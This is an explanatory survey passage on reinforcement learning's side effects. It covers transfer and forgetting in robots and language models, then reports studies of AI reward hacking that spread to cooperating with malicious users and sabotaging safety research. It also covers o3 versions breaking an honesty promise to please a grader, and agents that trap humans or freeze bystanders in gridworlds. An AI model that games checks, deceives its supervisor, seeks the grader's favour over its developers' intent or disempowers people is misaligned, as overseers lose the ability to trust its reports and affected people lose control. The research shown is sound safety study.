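Loss of plasticity is a general decline, but a network can also fail at one new task and then learn the next easily. In *Reset & Distill* (2024), Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues studied this kind of negative transfer with a simulated robot arm. They published a later version as *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

In the first experiment, the arm practised sweeping an object into a hole, then pushing an object around a wall, and finally closing a window, with three million steps for each task. Two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, could each learn the pushing and window tasks from scratch. After the sweeping task, both failed completely at pushing but were much more successful at closing the window. A general loss of plasticity would not explain why they recovered on the window task. Even with four remedies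 designed to preserve plasticity, the algorithms succeeded at pushing far less often than when they learned it from scratch.

Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks. They measured negative transfer as the agent's success rate on the second task minus its success rate when it learned that task from scratch. For longer sequences, they also measured forgetting, which is the drop from an agent's best earlier success rate on a task to its success rate at the end of the sequence. The table shows averages for SAC, where 0.50 means 50 percentage points. The researchers chose one sequence because it caused little negative transfer and the other because it caused a lot.

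| Method | Transfer, easy sequence | Forgetting, easy sequence | Transfer, hard sequence | Forgetting, hard sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training the same network | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Protect weights that mattered for old tasks | −0.07 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.51 |
| Rehearse old behaviour while learning | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| Reset and distil | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

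Rehearsal almost eliminated forgetting but did not reduce negative transfer in the hard sequence. An agent can therefore remember its old tasks well and still be much worse at learning new ones. Low forgetting can also result from having learned less in the first place. When researchers kept training the same network, PPO forgot less than SAC but had also learned fewer of the tasks.

The researchers' own method, reset and distil, uses two networks. They reset the first to random weights before it learns each task, and they train the second to imitate the first while also training it on samples from earlier tasks. This removes negative transfer because the first network keeps nothing from earlier tasks, but it also means that earlier tasks can't help it learn new ones. The method's transfer scores were all close to zero, as we would expect from an agent that learns every task separately.

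### What predicts help or harm?

Similarity between two rewards predicts whether learning one helps with the other less reliably than one might expect from the bound for successor features. Nauman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with several extra rewards, removing one at a time. On average, including a reward improved learning of the main task by 2%, but the effects ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. Rewards that were less correlated with the main one tended to help more. The correlation between similarity and benefit was −0.41, so similarity accounted for about a sixth of the variation in benefit.

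This is consistent with the bound, which concerns an agent that reuses a finished policy and so benefits if that policy already does nearly the right thing. An agent still building its representation may learn more from a reward that leads it to notice something new. All the rewards in this experiment also applied to the same body, so features such as balance and posture could be useful even for dissimilar rewards.

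Shared features can hinder learning when they suit the old task better than the new one. Ahn and colleagues tested a method that gives a freshly reset network access to features from earlier tasks. After a sweeping task, the network struggled to learn to push an object around a wall, but the same network succeeded without access to the old features.

Whether two tasks are compatible also depends on which one the agent learns first. With SAC, learning a pushing task first did little harm to later tasks, but agents often failed to learn pushing tasks that came second. Learning two tasks together may avoid some of this damage, because the network has to find features that work for both. Jaderberg et al. and Nauman et al. both included the extra goals throughout the main task's training. When Nauman et al. instead moved agents from one humanoid task to another, training on the second task's reward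 in advance changed later learning by between −12% and +25%.

A larger network can make use of more goals. In the 23-task comparison, extra rewards gave no benefit when the part of the network that estimates value had 300,000 parameters, but helped significantly when it had 2.5 million. Farebrother and colleagues found that their smallest networks learned the best features from ten or fewer random goals, while their largest learned the best features from 50 to 100. Network size may be relevant to the SafeLife result, in which one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, although that experiment gave each goal its own network.

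Varied experience also helps, even without varied rewards. Nauman and colleagues tested this on four tasks with the simulated dog. Some agents learned only from their own experience but scored it under all four rewards. Others used only their assigned reward but also received recordings from agents trained on the other three tasks, which gave them four times as much data. Both groups did better than agents with neither the extra rewards nor the recordings, and agents with both did best.

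On 18 tasks with the dog and the humanoid, agents that had to gather their own experience learned the main task best when they explored only for the main reward and used the alternative rewards afterwards. Agents that collected varied experience by pursuing the alternatives while exploring learned it less well, but still slightly better than agents trained on the main reward alone.

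## What does training a language model on one reward do to its other abilities?

A language model can usually write code, answer questions and hold a conversation before anyone trains it on a particular reward, so it has more abilities to lose than a robot arm trained from scratch. It may also have less to learn, because training can improve its scores just by making it use its existing skills more often.

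Developers often train these models on questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or coding tasks with tests. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 out of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to reproduce answers written by people or by another model.

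Both methods change parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. They also reinforce whatever else the chosen answers have in common, such as length, tone or a habit of skipping steps.

Training can change a model's abilities or its inclinations. An ability is something the model can do when a prompt calls for it or when it gets many attempts, while an inclination is something it tends to do. For example, a model that starts answering every question with a long proof may still be able to chat, and one that can report its own mistakes may stop doing so. Most test scores reflect both abilities and inclinations.

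### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics. Many were no better at other tasks, and some were worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred their gains better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, whatever their size or family.

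The models in this survey differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths questions. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote solutions, once with its long "thinking" mode and once without it, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, they used only the correct answers, to check the model's own attempts.

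The table shows average accuracy on four tests of each kind. "Other reasoning" covers science, coding, medicine and planning, and "non-reasoning" includes conversation and following instructions.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning, without the planning test | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, long solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 21.1 |
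| Supervised, short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 35.7 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 53.2 |

These averages come from the individual test scores. For reinforcement learning on other reasoning, the paper prints an average of 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0.

On the planning test, all three trained models rose from about 11% to between 65% and 69%. On the other reasoning tests, supervised fine-tuning hardly changed the model's score, while reinforcement learning raised it by almost ten points. The gap between the two methods was even larger on non-reasoning tests, where supervised fine-tuning on long solutions cut the model's score by more than half.

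Some of these changes may be in how a model tends to answer rather than in what it is able to answer. The original model scored only 10% on a test of conversational questions, but a model of its size probably knew more of the answers. Huan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so we can't tell how often a model didn't know the answer and how often it knew the answer but didn't give it in the expected form.

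Their main summary measure, the Transferability Index, can also mislead. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. On non-reasoning tests, the index is −41 for the model trained on long solutions and −250 for the one trained on short solutions. The second model lost less on these tests, but its index is lower because it gained so little in mathematics.

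### Which subjects benefit?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. They then tested the models on all six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables.

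The model improved at mathematics, code and science even when its training examples came from another subject. It improved little at the other three subjects unless it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model's original training had already included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so practice in almost any subject could bring out what it had learned. Within a subject, training on other subjects raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

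Whether training on one subject helps or harms another can depend on the difficulty of the examples. Cheng and colleagues found that transfer was less reliable when they trained the smaller model mostly on hard maths problems rather than a full range. The hard set raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, from 15.8% to 21.7%. But its best score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, was 73.1%, compared with 82.3% after training on the full range.

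Models trained on a mix of all six subjects did about as well on each test as models trained only on the relevant subject, and sometimes better. The mixed training set contained as many examples from each subject as the single-subject sets, so it was six times as large and needed more training. The result shows that the subjects interfered little with one another, but it doesn't show that variety is better for a fixed amount of computing power.

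Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether training had given the models new abilities, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set. It will solve 5% of them with one attempt at each, and about 96% with 64 attempts at each. Now suppose training raises its chance to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. It will solve 40% with one attempt at each, eight times as many as before, but it can no longer solve the other half of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

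Something similar happened on AIME with the 7-billion-parameter model. It did better after training when given only a few attempts per problem, but the original model caught up at 64 attempts. The larger model stayed ahead of its original version at every number of attempts tested. On a logic puzzle that the models had probably seen less often, training let both sizes solve problems that the original models didn't solve even with many attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore add abilities as well as bring out existing ones. But pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability, because it also depends on how much randomness the researchers allow in the model's answers.

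### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In the robot-arm experiments, agents trained with reinforcement learning forgot almost everything about earlier tasks. Language models seem to forget much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tried to find out why.

They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task. As the model improved on that task, its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training in mathematics.

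Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers *on the new task* had moved from its original answers. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over questions from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and $\pi(y)$ is that probability after training. The divergence is 0 if these probabilities haven't changed, and large if training has nearly eliminated answers that used to be common.

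Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and the original model usually gives A. Reinforcement learning rewards both, so it mainly removes the wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always give B also trains the model to stop giving A.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
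| After supervised fine-tuning on B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but one has moved much further from where it started.

The researchers tested this idea in a small network that classified images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the network's weights had changed. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

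Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its original answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A network trained to copy the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning forgot roughly as much as the network it copied. In these experiments, forgetting depended more on the answers the network learned to give than on the training method.

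Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original because the model learns from its own attempts. Another explanation was that it also learns from wrong answers, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not. To test these explanations separately, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on only its own correct answers, and it still forgot little. A model trained with a method that used another model's wrong answers forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning.

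Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the closest policy that is always correct. However, the theorem measures closeness as KL(π‖π₀), with the two models swapped in the formula. In the small network, this version predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93% of the variation. Nobody has explained why a large change on one task should damage another. The study also didn't test models as large as the leading laboratories' systems.

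Another result from Huan and colleagues suggests that distance is not the whole explanation. They measured how far the models' internal representations moved on non-reasoning questions. The shift was almost the same after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after supervised fine-tuning on long solutions (38.2), yet the reinforcement-learning model scored 53.2 on those questions and the fine-tuned model scored 21.1. The models differed more clearly in their output probabilities, which are closer to what Shenfeld and colleagues measured.

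### Learning from random rewards

A language model can improve at mathematics even when its rewards are random, which suggests that the improvement does not always come from what the reward measures. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards often produced no improvement in models from the Llama and OLMo families.

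*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. One is decided by a coin toss. Another gives 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, and a third gives 1 only for matching a wrong answer that the model often produces. The paper argues that the gains are unreliable because of data contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. If so, training could raise the score by prompting the model to recall answers, without making it better at mathematics.

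*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for signs of such recall inside the network and identified layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to memory. But it treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to solve the question would show the same pattern, so this definition assumes part of what the study set out to explain.

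*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on memorised answers. GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer, which is known as clipping. The paper argues that, with clipping, training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, even though such rewards favour no answer over any other and their effects might be expected to cancel out. The training problems came from datasets that aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so the paper argues that the model had not seen them. That alone doesn't rule out the model having seen the test problems.

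Less variety can help if the model's most common method is a good one. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing out code, even when it can't run it, and that training raised the share of these answers from 65% to more than 90%. Suppose this method succeeds 60% of the time and the alternative 30%. Using it for 90% of problems instead of 65% would raise accuracy from 49.5% to 57%. If the most common method were the weaker one, the same change would lower accuracy from 40.5% to 33%. This would explain why the result depends on the model family, and the improvement would come entirely from using the better method more often.

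These findings also affect how we read the studies of transfer, because the controlled experiments by Huan, Cheng and Shenfeld and their colleagues all used Qwen models. If a Qwen model gets better at mathematics after training on code, the code may not have taught it anything useful. Comparing it with a model given random rewards on the same code problems would help show how much of the improvement came from learning to code.

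### Habits that come along with correct answers

Training can also change how a model behaves in ways the reward doesn't mention. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Give each answer a trait score $s$, such as 1 if it sounds overconfident and 0 if it doesn't, and let $T_t$ be the average score at training step $t$. Let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which that step multiplies the answer's probability. Then

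$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

The covariance is positive if training favours answers with the trait, whether or not the trait is the reason.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.1 and of wrong ones by 0.9. If 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound overconfident, the step raises the share of overconfident answers from 50% to 51%. Many such steps can add up to a large change. If overconfidence were equally common in correct and wrong answers, the step would not change that share.

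*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* ran toy experiments that kept the rewards fixed and varied how strongly they were linked to the trait. The reward rose in exactly the same way each time, but the trait changed differently. Developers who watch only the reward could therefore miss changes in the trait.

### Cheating that spreads

A more serious case is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to do this can lead to other misbehaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding tasks where some of them worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research, neither of which the training had rewarded.

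Safety training on ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures were more effective: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer goes against its instructions, and the model is less likely to misbehave in other situations where its instructions forbid it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cites later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour.

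Preventing the cheating is hard because developers have to detect it first. If they penalise every cheat that a monitor catches, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that lets the model learn from detected cheats but confines the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. Removing these parameters can also remove cheating that the monitor never detected. So far the researchers have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

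### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns a high score behave the same as long as the score accurately reflects what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

1. They produced thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In another set, the preferences were reversed.
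2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership preferred, never how a model behaved, so the model couldn't just imitate an example.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each did what its documents said the grader rewarded.

The researchers didn't put these preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise the test. When they tried this with GPT-5.5, it did.

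They first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They then applied it to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

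| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version could keep a promise, since it did so 91% of the time when its documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. Its inclination to do so had changed, and now depended much more on what the grader was supposed to reward. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behavior. The documents about finishing the task did not cause the dishonesty, since the 87% figure was close to its rate before it saw any documents.

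The same trend appeared for harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, changing the grader's supposed preference shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points before this training and by 86 points after it. This may help explain how cheating spreads, if the model learns to seek high scores in general and not just to use a particular trick.

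These results may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues measured the tendency mainly in coding tasks, and the o3 versions they used differ from the released model, which had safety training. It is still unclear which features of training produce the tendency.

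### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result, a definition that does not require the model to have desires. Training strengthens such a pattern if the behaviour it produces earns reward. On this view, reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower habits because it can be useful in any task with a grader.

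Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. The variety of the training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more varied the training has to be.

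In a simplified version of the argument, a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a trick suited to one environment as to use the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each successful update multiplies the odds of the strategy it rewards by 1.05, and there are 200 updates. If they all take place in one environment, both strategies benefit equally, so the trick stays 1,000 times as likely. If the updates are spread evenly over 20 environments that each need a different trick, each trick benefits only 10 times, and its odds rise by a factor of 1.6. The general strategy benefits all 200 times, so its odds rise by a factor of about 17,000, making it more than 10 times as likely as any one trick.

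The variety that helped Cheng and colleagues' models do well in all six subjects could therefore also encourage a model to do whatever its grader rewards. But trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and varied training would reinforce it just as much if the grader always rewarded it. The two strategies earn different rewards only when the grader makes a mistake. Reward-seeking earns more in those cases, so adding environments with the same kinds of grading mistakes would not correct the problem.

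## What happens to other people's ability to pursue their goals?

An agent can preserve its own options by taking away other people's. For example, one agent takes food from a diner so that it can still do later tasks.

Suppose a robot and a tenant share a building with a locked storeroom that has only one key. Each may later have a job to do in the storeroom, worth a reward of 1 on completion. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot has just finished work in the storeroom and is holding the key. Each attainable value in the table assumes that the other party doesn't take the key first.

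| What the robot does | Robot's steps to a later job | Robot's attainable value | Tenant's steps to a later job | Tenant's attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the key | 3 | 0.73 | impossible | 0 |
| Hangs the key on its hook | 6 | 0.53 | 4 | 0.66 |
| Leaves the storeroom unlocked | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.73 |

Hanging up the key lowers the robot's ability to pursue its goals by 0.20 and raises the tenant's by 0.66. AUP would penalise the robot for giving the key back, because doing nothing here means keeping it. But leaving the door unlocked is best for both, so the robot and the tenant don't have to be in conflict.

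### A human and an AI in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, examined whether positions that give an AI more power tend to leave a human with less. They put two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze with 31 cells and calculated each agent's power.

1. They drew a random goal for each agent, independently of the other's. Each goal gave every state a reward between 0 and 1, where a state is a pair of positions, one for each agent.
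2. They trained the human to pursue its goal in a fixed environment, then froze its policy.
3. They trained the AI to pursue its own goal in the presence of this unchanging human.
4. For every state, they averaged the future reward each agent would collect over many pairs of goals.

The AI's figure is power in the usual sense, because the AI follows the best available policy. The human's figure is lower than the human's true power, because the human keeps a policy learned before the AI started to optimise, which leaves out anything a person could regain by adapting. Harris and Suo chose this design to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do.

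The table shows the correlation between the two agents' power across all states. In one version the agents could stand in the same cell, and in the other they couldn't.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations were negative, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. Preventing the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they were adjacent, which reduced both agents' power and gave them a common interest in keeping apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

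The results for agents that could share a cell are harder to apply to real conflicts. Neither agent could obstruct the other, so the AI affected the human only because the random rewards depended on both positions. A human who cared only about their own position would have lost nothing. The corridor result is more convincing because being trapped is bad for almost any goal. But it comes from a single maze, and the correlations don't show how often the AI would block the way.

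### When an assistant harms a bystander

An assistant can also reduce one person's control while trying to help another. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in 5-by-5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant.

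The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a reward of 1 on arrival and then get a new goal. Boxes can block their way, and only the assistant can move the boxes. One type of assistant infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. The other doesn't know the goal and maximises the user's empowerment, measured here by how much the user's choice of action affects where the user will be three steps later. The estimate assumes everyone moves at random after that choice.

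For each person $i$, Yang and colleagues add up empowerment $E_i$ over an episode:

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t E_i(s_t)\right]$$

The assistant maximises $J_i$ for the user only. The researchers count the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. They tested 100 generated layouts for each set of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
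|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. The goal-inferring assistant may have frozen the bystander so often because the bystander's movements interfered with its plan for the user. The other assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to intervene.

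The bystander lost control in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. In a third case, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need to go there.

This last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident. An assistant that did nothing would have left the bystander just as trapped. The baseline may also have lowered the 27% figure, since a random assistant with the power to freeze people will sometimes use it. The percentages don't measure how often assistants harm bystanders in homes or offices, because they count small and large losses alike and come from layouts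 generated by a program that placed boxes around the user at the start.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander more often than the random assistant does. If these extra actions have a total discounted frequency of 5 and the bystander loses at least 0.2 from each, the total loss is at least 1. If the bystander gains at most 0.6 from everything else the assistant does, the net loss is at least 0.4. The theorem mainly adds up gains and losses, so it doesn't predict which assistants will take such actions.

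To test one remedy, the researchers had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 new layouts. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's. Someone who buys an assistant may not accept that loss, and the researchers offer no rule for how much weight to give the bystander.

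### Giving the agent a share of other people's rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's interests into the agent's reward directly. In their basic model, the agent finishes its task and then others act in whatever state it leaves behind. When the agent finishes in state $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

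Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward for the last step, and each $V$ is a possible value function for someone who acts later, with probability $P(V)$. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much the agent counts its own reward and other people's. The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues has a similar form, but it rewards the agent for what the agent itself could do later.

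In one experiment, two agents work at the same time, and each has to make a box in a locked factory. There is one key, and every step gives a reward of −1. The first agent learns its policy with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and receives a share $\alpha_2$ of the other agent's reward, while the second follows fixed rules.

| Weight on the second agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
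|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second agent 90 better off, so it is worthwhile if $\alpha_2$ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting leaves the first agent another 8 worse off and the second agent 8 better off, so it is worthwhile only if $\alpha_2$ is above 1. Most of the harm in this example comes from complete indifference to the second agent, and even a very small weight prevents it.

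The result also depends on how the agent combines different people's interests. In another example, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for the others. If it maximises their average value, it puts the doll close to most of them. If it maximises the worst-off person's value, it puts the doll closer to whoever is furthest away. If it is penalised for their losses but gets no credit for their gains, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one person worse off.

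Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how an agent could learn other people's value functions. Rewards for different people may also be on different scales, so someone whose rewards are large numbers could dominate the sum. And if the agent expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind, it may avoid finishing. The researchers prove that this won't happen if there is no discounting, every step has a cost and the agent has some policy that is certain to finish.

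### Helping without knowing the goal

Empowerment avoids the need to learn what people value. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add a measure of the person's empowerment to the agent's ordinary reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,E_{\text{human}}$$

They compared this with goal inference in a grid where blocks surround a simulated person. The table shows the results when the person starts in the centre.

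| How the agent helps | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all possible squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the agent put a block on the person's true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the agent no new evidence about what they wanted. Maximising empowerment avoided this problem but took longer, so it is most useful when the agent has little idea what the person wants.

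Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow, so the researchers instead trained the copilot with a bonus based on the spread of positions the lander reached in ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the bonus. The copilot helped mainly by keeping the lander stable.

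*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to coding assistants. The researchers trained an assistant on the parts of programs that a language model found easy to predict, so that it would write the obvious code and stop when the programmer had a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a model without this training that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study covered only two competitive programming problems, and the assistant had only one person to consider.

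### Maximising everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should increase the power of all the people it affects. They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want to reach. If $V_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$, their power in bits is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^{2}$$

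Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the robot for making people's choices reliable. Unlike attainable value, $V_g$ depends on what people would actually do. Heitzig and Potham assume that people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning, and that people expect the worst from the robot unless it has committed to something better. Heitzig and Potham chose this last assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

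To combine different people's power, the robot tries to minimise a total that, in its simplest form, is

$$\sum_h 2^{-W_h}$$

where $W_h$ is the power of person $h$. Suppose two people have two certain options each. The total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's choice, that person contributes 1, so the total will be above 1 however many options the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to protect a person's last choice in this way.

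The protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have two options each, the total is 1.5. If one of them is left with a single option and the other two get five each, the total falls to 1.4, so the robot would make that change. A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), replaces the exponent $-W_h$ with $-\xi W_h$. It proves that no gains to k others who start with two options each can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice if k is at most $2^\xi - 1$. Protecting that choice against gains to a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20, whereas the earlier paper used 1.

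The formula also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it first asks them to confirm, the chance rises to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly.

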